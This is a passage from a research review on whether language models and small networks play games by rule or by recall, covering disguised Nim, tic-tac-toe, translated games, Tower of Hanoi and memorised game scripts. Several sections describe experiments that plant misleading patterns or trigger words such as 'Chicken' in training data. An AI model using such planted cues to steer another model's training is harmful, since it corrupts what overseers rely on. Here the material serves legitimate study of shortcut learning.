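It is less clear that all of these questions were memorised. Yan and colleagues put a question in this group if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. This would also include questions the model answers correctly only some of the time. In the layer experiment, the model from before reinforcement learning scored 78% on the same group. A more selective version of the intervention removed only 19 of the 128 new successes.

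The study shows that a higher score after reinforcement learning is not enough to conclude that a model has learned a rule. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by testing on new problems, as in the matrix games. The study's evidence comes from one family of models, and it doesn't show that correct rewards mainly produce recall.

### Learning from good and bad answers

Preference-based training gives a model examples of bad answers as well as good ones. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single answers marked as good or bad.

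Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared both methods with supervised fine-tuning. They planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data, then tested the models on a wider range of questions. Each cell gives average accuracy for three sizes of Llama model, first with 10% and then with 90%:

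| Pattern in the correct answers | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: found only in the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
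| Documents: always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning is better for questions about documents. But these differences were already present when only 10% of the data had the pattern, and the study had no comparison with clean data, so the methods may differ only in how well they teach each task.

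The change from 10% to 90% is better evidence of a shortcut. By that measure, most of the patterns had little effect, and the largest drops were in models trained with supervised fine-tuning on documents. Even this comparison isn't entirely fair, because supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate four to seven times higher than the other methods. The patterns may have affected the preference-trained models less because training changed those models less.

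### How the game is written down

The form of the input affects which procedures are easy to compute, and so which ones a network is likely to learn first. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small transformers, not language models, that learned by trial and error. Nine coloured shapes lie on a 6 × 6 board with a bucket at each corner. A hidden rule determines which piece may go into which bucket, and the only feedback the network gets is whether each move is allowed.

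Mathew and colleagues described the same board in two ways. The *map encoding* has a separate map of the board for each colour and each shape, so a red square appears on both the red map and the square map. The *object encoding* lists each piece with its colour, shape and coordinates. They measured difficulty mainly by how many moves a network made before it got ten in a row right:

| Difficulty | Map encoding | Object encoding |
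|---|---|---|
| Easiest | The piece's quarter of the board decides the bucket | Colour, shape or quarter decides the bucket; clear one colour or shape at a time |
| Next | Take pieces by closeness to a bucket, or in reading order | Use the buckets in a fixed order |
| Harder | Colour or shape decides the bucket; clear one colour or shape at a time | Take pieces in reading order or by closeness to a bucket |
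| Harder still | Use the buckets in a fixed order | – |
| Hardest | Take one piece of each colour or shape in turn, sometimes with extra conditions | Same |

A rule based on colour is easier with the object encoding because the network doesn't have to match a piece across several maps. Rules based on location are easier with the map encoding, where each square has its own place in the input. Whether a rule is simpler than a shortcut can therefore depend on how researchers encode the game position.

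Mathew and colleagues also tested each encoding on unfamiliar boards. When they trained networks with the map encoding on only half of the squares, like the white squares of a chessboard, error rates were usually 25% to 35% on familiar squares and 55% to 75% when pieces could appear anywhere. This is weak evidence that the networks hadn't learned the rules, because the inputs for the other squares were always zero in training and training included no moves from them.

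In the test of the object encoding, the researchers increased the number of pieces from 9 to 16. Errors rose only modestly when colour or shape determined the bucket, but often much more when the rule concerned order. These results can't show which encoding generalises better, because the two tests changed different things.

Mathew and colleagues trained a network on one rule and measured how quickly it then learned another. With the object encoding, learning one bucket order helped with other bucket orders, and learning one assignment of colours or shapes to buckets helped with other assignments. But learning a bucket order often slowed later learning of colour or shape rules, and vice versa.

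Transfer was much less predictable with the map encoding. Networks that had already learned to use the buckets in clockwise order sometimes took longer to relearn that rule than untrained networks took to learn it. They may have learned an unstable procedure the first time, though the measure of learning speed could also be noisy.

Prior practice helped most with a rule that combines reading order with closeness to a bucket. After practising the two parts separately, networks with the object encoding learned the combination in about a fifth of the usual number of moves, while networks with the map encoding gained little. Some of the object networks also learned faster after practising rules that were not part of the combination, so they may have learned something more general, such as how to read the board, rather than how to combine two rules they already knew. Researchers could test this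 by checking whether a network trained on both parts follows the combined rule on its first moves, before any feedback.

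## Do large pretrained models play known games by rule or by recall?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote or chose the training data. They usually can't check what a large pretrained model was trained on, and for a game as famous as Nim they should assume that the training data included the winning strategy.

Remembering the strategy still counts as using a rule, wherever the model learned it. A model that has read about the nim-sum and correctly computes it for unfamiliar piles is using a rule in the same way as a student who learned long division from a teacher. But if the model has only stored positions and their best moves, it will fail on positions it hasn't stored.

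In a small game, even a perfect score doesn't show whether a model is using the rule or recalling moves. Nim with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 has only 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384 possible positions, including the empty table, so a model could have memorized a move for each.

All five models that Oh and colleagues tested did much better at Nim than at the less famous Fibonacci Nim, which hints at recall. When prompted to describe the game and write a general strategy before choosing a move, GPT-4o-mini improved its accuracy from 75% to 100% in Nim and from 33% to 49% in Fibonacci Nim. It had evidently learned more about Nim than it used by default. But the two games also differ in difficulty, so a better test would keep the same game and change only how it looks.

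### Nim with light bulbs

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, did this with obfuscated games, which have a new story or notation but the same legal moves and outcomes. They used misère Nim, in which whoever takes the last object loses, with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7. They rewrote it in three ways:

- *Light bulbs:* Four bulbs replace the piles. A player dims one bulb by any amount, and whoever switches off the last light loses.
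- *Adding:* Players add stones to the piles until each reaches a fixed size. Whoever completes the last pile loses.
- *Escape story:* Four characters, each in their own row of a grid, flee a danger coming from the left. A player moves one character any number of cells to the right, and whoever helps the last one escape loses.

Each model played 100 games of each version against a program that plays perfectly, moving second in half of them. Rada and Lisý measured the share of each model's moves that were optimal, leaving out positions where every legal move was equally good. The starting position is lost for the first player, so a model could make a mistake only in the 50 games where it moved second. The reported confidence intervals imply about 150 scored moves per model and version, so a model with a perfect score could still have an error rate of up to about 2%.

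They grouped the models into three tiers by expected ability. The last column gives the share of reasoning summaries that mentioned Nim by name in the adding version, which caused the largest drops in accuracy:

| Model | Tier | Ordinary wording | Adding version | Named Nim in the adding version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Efficient | 95.5% | 97.9% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Efficient | 100% | 95.4% | 93.6% |
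| GPT-OSS 120B | Efficient | 98.0% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | Intermediate | 99.3% | 96.1% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Intermediate | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Intermediate | 100% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Frontier | 100% | 100% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Frontier | 100% | 100% | 98.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Frontier | 100% | 99.2% | 71.3% |

The frontier models played almost perfectly in every version. Most of the other models stayed close to optimal in the light bulb and escape story versions.

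GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named Nim less often in the adding version but still played almost perfectly. Rada and Lisý take this as a sign that the models were reasoning about the position rather than recalling a strategy. GPT-OSS, by contrast, named Nim in 96% of its summaries and played worst.

But a model can recognise a game without naming it, as Rada and Lisý acknowledge, and their results suggest that this happens often. In one version of tic-tac-toe, they only left out the game's name and replaced X and O with B and W. GPT-5.4 named the game in 49% of its summaries, and GLM-5.2 in 42%. It's hard to believe that either model failed to recognise tic-tac-toe in the rest. A model could also compute the nim-sum as an "exclusive-or" without mentioning Nim. It would be more informative to compare each model's accuracy on moves where it named the game with its accuracy on moves where it didn't.

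### What a disguise leaves in place

Disguising Nim doesn't prevent recall if the model can translate the light bulbs back into piles, because it can then use anything it remembers about the game, including individual positions. The starting position, with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, is also especially famous because characters play it in the 1961 film *Last Year at Marienbad*.

The misère rule, under which whoever takes the last object loses, is better evidence than the disguises. For most of the game, the ordinary strategy of leaving a nim-sum of 0 still works. It fails when only one pile has more than one object. With piles of 1, 1 and 3, a player following the ordinary strategy takes all 3 objects, leaving two piles of 1, and loses. The winning move is to take 2, leaving three piles of 1.

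In each game, a winning player meets exactly one position with a single pile larger than 1. The game starts with three such piles, and each move changes only one pile, so this position must occur. Its nim-sum is not 0, so it is the winning player's turn. Each of the 50 games therefore included a position where the ordinary formula and the misère rule conflict. Six of the nine models won all 50 games in the ordinary wording, so they can't simply have applied the formula for ordinary Nim. They may still have remembered the misère correction, which the same textbooks explain.

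The adding version could also reveal a misapplied formula. Suppose the piles start empty and must reach 1, 3, 5 and 7. The opponent puts 2 stones on the pile that needs 5, so the piles still need 1, 3, 3 and 7. The winning reply is to put 6 stones on the last pile, which leaves 1, 3, 3 and 1 to add. A model that applied the formula to the stones on the table, rather than the stones still to be added, would use 0, 0, 2 and 0, put 2 stones on another pile to match, and lose.

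An average score could hide this mistake. With these pile sizes, the stones on the table and the stones still missing have the same nim-sum whenever the pile that needs 5 has 0, 1, 4 or 5 stones. This is true of two-thirds of all positions, and in many of them the mistaken method would still find a winning move. Scoring the other third separately would show whether this mistake caused GPT-OSS's errors.

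Researchers could also change the rules so that the usual strategy gives the wrong move, then test whether a model adapts. In ordinary Nim with piles of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move is to take 2 from the pile of 3. If players may take at most 4 objects per turn, each pile counts as its remainder after division by 5, and the only winning move is to take 1 from the pile of 4. A model that applied the usual formula and ignored the limit would still take 2 from the pile of 3.

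### Tic-tac-toe as arithmetic

Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe more thoroughly. In one version, players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. These numbers fit in a 3 × 3 magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so claiming a number is the same as marking a cell. A second version adds 5 to every number, which makes the target 30. The third is the first version retold as a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

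The table gives the share of optimal moves for the six models with the most relevant results. The other three varied by less than 5 points.

| Model | Ordinary | Numbers 1–9 | Numbers 6–14 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 90.1% | 77.9% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 72.1% |
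| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 100% | 93.7% | 95.9% |

Rada and Lisý describe performance as largely unchanged, which is fair for the strongest models, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 made about six times as many mistakes in the river story as in the ordinary game. Oddly, several models played better with numbers than with a grid. Rada and Lisý suggest that these models knew the magic square as a famous puzzle. Another possibility is that adding three numbers is easier for a language model than finding a diagonal in a text grid.

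These results make it unlikely that the models depended only on remembered tic-tac-toe boards. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its summaries when the numbers ran from 6 to 14, but 99% of its moves were optimal.

Connect Four is also well known, but it has no short formula like the nim-sum. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random, and lost all ten against a search program that sometimes makes mistakes. They lasted only about ten moves on average. Ten games per opponent is a small sample, but the results fit the idea that these models play Nim well because they can apply a compact published method, but play much worse when they have to search.

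### The same opening in eight languages

Translating a game changes its surface without adding a story. Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issue*, translated six games into eight languages and had small models play against copies of themselves, with each copy receiving the game in its assigned language. The numbers and the format for moves stayed the same. In their version of Nim, the starting position has only one winning first move. The table shows how often each model found it in five of the languages:

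| Model | English | Chinese | French | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.8% | 74.3% | 24.6% | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 34.6% | 20.8% | 31.3% | 8.0% | 10.8% |

Qwen3-4B found the winning move twenty times as often when asked in English as in Hebrew, even though the piles were the same. A procedure that works only in some languages doesn't meet the definition of a rule, because the question is equally valid in Hebrew and English. Gemma's near-perfect score is for a single position, so it doesn't show whether Gemma calculated the move or remembered it.

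Cheng and colleagues also counted how often the models mentioned the optimal strategy. Qwen mentioned it about as often in French as in English, so its trouble in French was probably in carrying out the calculation. In Hebrew it mentioned the strategy far less often, which suggests that it often failed to recall it at all. For Ministral, 70% of the mentions in Arabic games came from the 3.7% of game logs in which the model switched to Latin script of its own accord. The strategy was somewhere in the model, but Arabic rarely brought it out. (The counts are crude, because a model can mention the strategy many times in one game.)

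A further experiment varied the language of the game and the language of the reasoning separately. Gemma played tic-tac-toe worst in German, with a margin (wins minus losses, as a share of all games) of −0.22. When it received the game in German but reasoned in English, its margin rose to +0.20, close to the +0.25 it achieved entirely in English. So Gemma could read the board in German, and most of the problem came from reasoning in German. The same kind of change helped much less in a simple form of poker.

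The three models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues warn that larger ones may behave differently. But size can't explain the contrast between Gemma and Qwen, since the researchers chose models of similar size.

### Masking the names

In Nim, a model can find the right move without having seen the position before. Remembering the plot helps more in a game like *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom video game in which the player has to spot contradictions in witnesses' testimony. Fans have published transcripts of the game online.

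*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested how well models remembered the game by asking them to write out the evidence and cross-examinations from its first two cases, then measuring how similar their texts were to the real scripts. The two real scripts had a similarity of 0.60 to each other. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.86 and 0.90 against the originals, so it had evidently remembered specific content. Across 11 models, those that remembered the script more accurately also tended to get higher game scores (correlation 0.77).

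That correlation doesn't show that memory caused the higher scores, because a more capable model might both remember more and reason better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had almost the same total similarity, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6 points in the game and o1 scored 26.

The researchers then replaced the names of characters and items with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", and paraphrased the background and the main contradictions. They also told the models to forget the game and to explain their reasoning. Across the six models they retested, the correlation between similarity and game score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. They concluded that the correlation had disappeared, but with only six models, any correlation below about 0.81 fails the usual test of significance, so a substantial link may remain. Because they made all the changes at once, the experiment also can't show how much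 replacing the names contributed.

A clearer test would compare each model's score before and after changing the names, while keeping the other instructions the same. If a model relied on the transcript, its score should fall.

### Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing

The best-known dispute about recall in large models concerns single-player puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning models of the time on four puzzles that can be made gradually larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In their river crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own partner is present.

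The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they were still under their token limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river crossings are rare online, so the model may have seen few of them in training.

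Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were unfair. The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each disk, so a full list soon exceeds the longest answer a model can produce. Some of the river crossings were also impossible, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. Lawsen reported that several models did well with 15 disks when asked to write a program that prints the moves. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could easily write that program from memory.

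The table shows how far answer length could explain the failures, assuming ten tokens per move. The last column gives the chance of a flawless answer from a model that follows the right procedure but gets one move in a thousand wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0% |

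The models could produce up to 64,000 tokens, which is too few to write out the solution for 15 disks but enough for 8 or 10. Occasional slips would greatly reduce accuracy at 10 disks, even for a model that knew the rule.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) retested both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let models give their solutions in stages, which made output length much less of a constraint, but the models still failed at about eight disks. When the researchers removed the impossible river crossings, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

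That result is less impressive than it sounds. More than five pairs can cross only if the boat holds at least four people, and then a simple routine works for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over. The original failure with three pairs still counts, because that puzzle has a solution.

Both sides were partly right, but neither established whether the models were using rules. A model that fails on a long puzzle might have run out of space, made a single mistake, lost track of the position, or never learned the procedure. Researchers could distinguish some of these causes by giving the model a position from the middle of a long solution and asking for only the next move.

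### Do findings about small networks carry over?

The most detailed evidence about shortcuts comes from small networks trained on one task. The models in this section are larger, start with more knowledge and can write out their reasoning. One reason to expect some findings to carry over is that larger models can also learn arbitrary associations from their training data.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. When they made its answers begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. The opening contains no mathematics, but 83% of the computer-generated reasoning examples used in the model's mid-training (a stage between pretraining and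 fine-tuning) began with "Okay".

To find out whether the data caused the effect, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mixture and repeated the mid-training:

| Word that opens the answer | Trained on the original mixture | Trained on the edited mixture |
|---|---|---|
| "Chicken" on MATH-500 | 2.4% | 37.2% |
| "Chicken" on GSM8K, a set of school word problems | 2.2% | 60.6% |

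Before the edit, the model responded to "Chicken" by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. Afterwards, it solved the problem it had been given, though in other contexts it still used the word for a bird or food. Similarly, after "step by step" was replaced with "duck duck goose" in the data, telling the model to "think duck duck goose" gave 17% accuracy, compared with 6% before the edit.

This is strong causal evidence, because the training runs used the same starting model, order of examples and random seed. It also shows that planted associations aren't confined to tiny networks. But "Chicken" only prompted the model to start reasoning, whereas each player's name in the Nim example revealed the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a 7-billion-parameter model would learn to copy an answer from a cue when it could calculate it instead.

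A model's prior knowledge can limit the effect of new training data. The edited mixture no longer contained "Okay", but the model still scored 38.3% when researchers supplied the word as the opening. Wang and colleagues think the association survived because the model had begun to learn it before mid-training. Similarly, a pretrained model that can already divide may keep that ability after fine-tuning on Nim questions with misleading names, while a small network trained from scratch might never learn to divide.

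Written reasoning can remove some of the small networks' difficulties. Zhou and Riis's network had to judge a Nim position in a single pass and never learned to with seven piles, but a model that writes out its work can calculate the nim-sum one column at a time. In tic-tac-toe, Rada and Lisý found that GPT-5 nano played optimal moves 73% of the time at low reasoning effort and 88% at high effort, while its output grew from about 1,100 to 7,200 tokens per move. It's unclear why the extra reasoning would have helped so much if the model had only been recalling moves.

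However, reasoning can also depend on cues. Olmo-3-7B could already solve many of the problems it got wrong, but its success depended heavily on the first few tokens it generated. A large model may therefore have learned a rule but fail to apply it because of an irrelevant feature of the text, as Qwen did when the language changed.

Model size alone is a poor guide to which findings will carry over. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as large as Olmo. They suggest the training data may explain the difference, since Olmo's contained many examples of reasoning with similar openings.

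The scores and specific failures of small networks are therefore weak predictors of how large models will perform. The problem of interpreting a test still applies to large models, because it comes from the test, not the model's size.

Researchers could test the rest more directly by combining the two kinds of experiment. They could add Nim questions to two copies of Olmo's mid-training mixture, pairing each player's name with a winning move in one and shuffling the names in the other, and then give both trained models the same conflict test. Testing each model with and without written reasoning would show whether reasoning reduces the name's influence on the answer or only produces a justification for the answer the name suggests.
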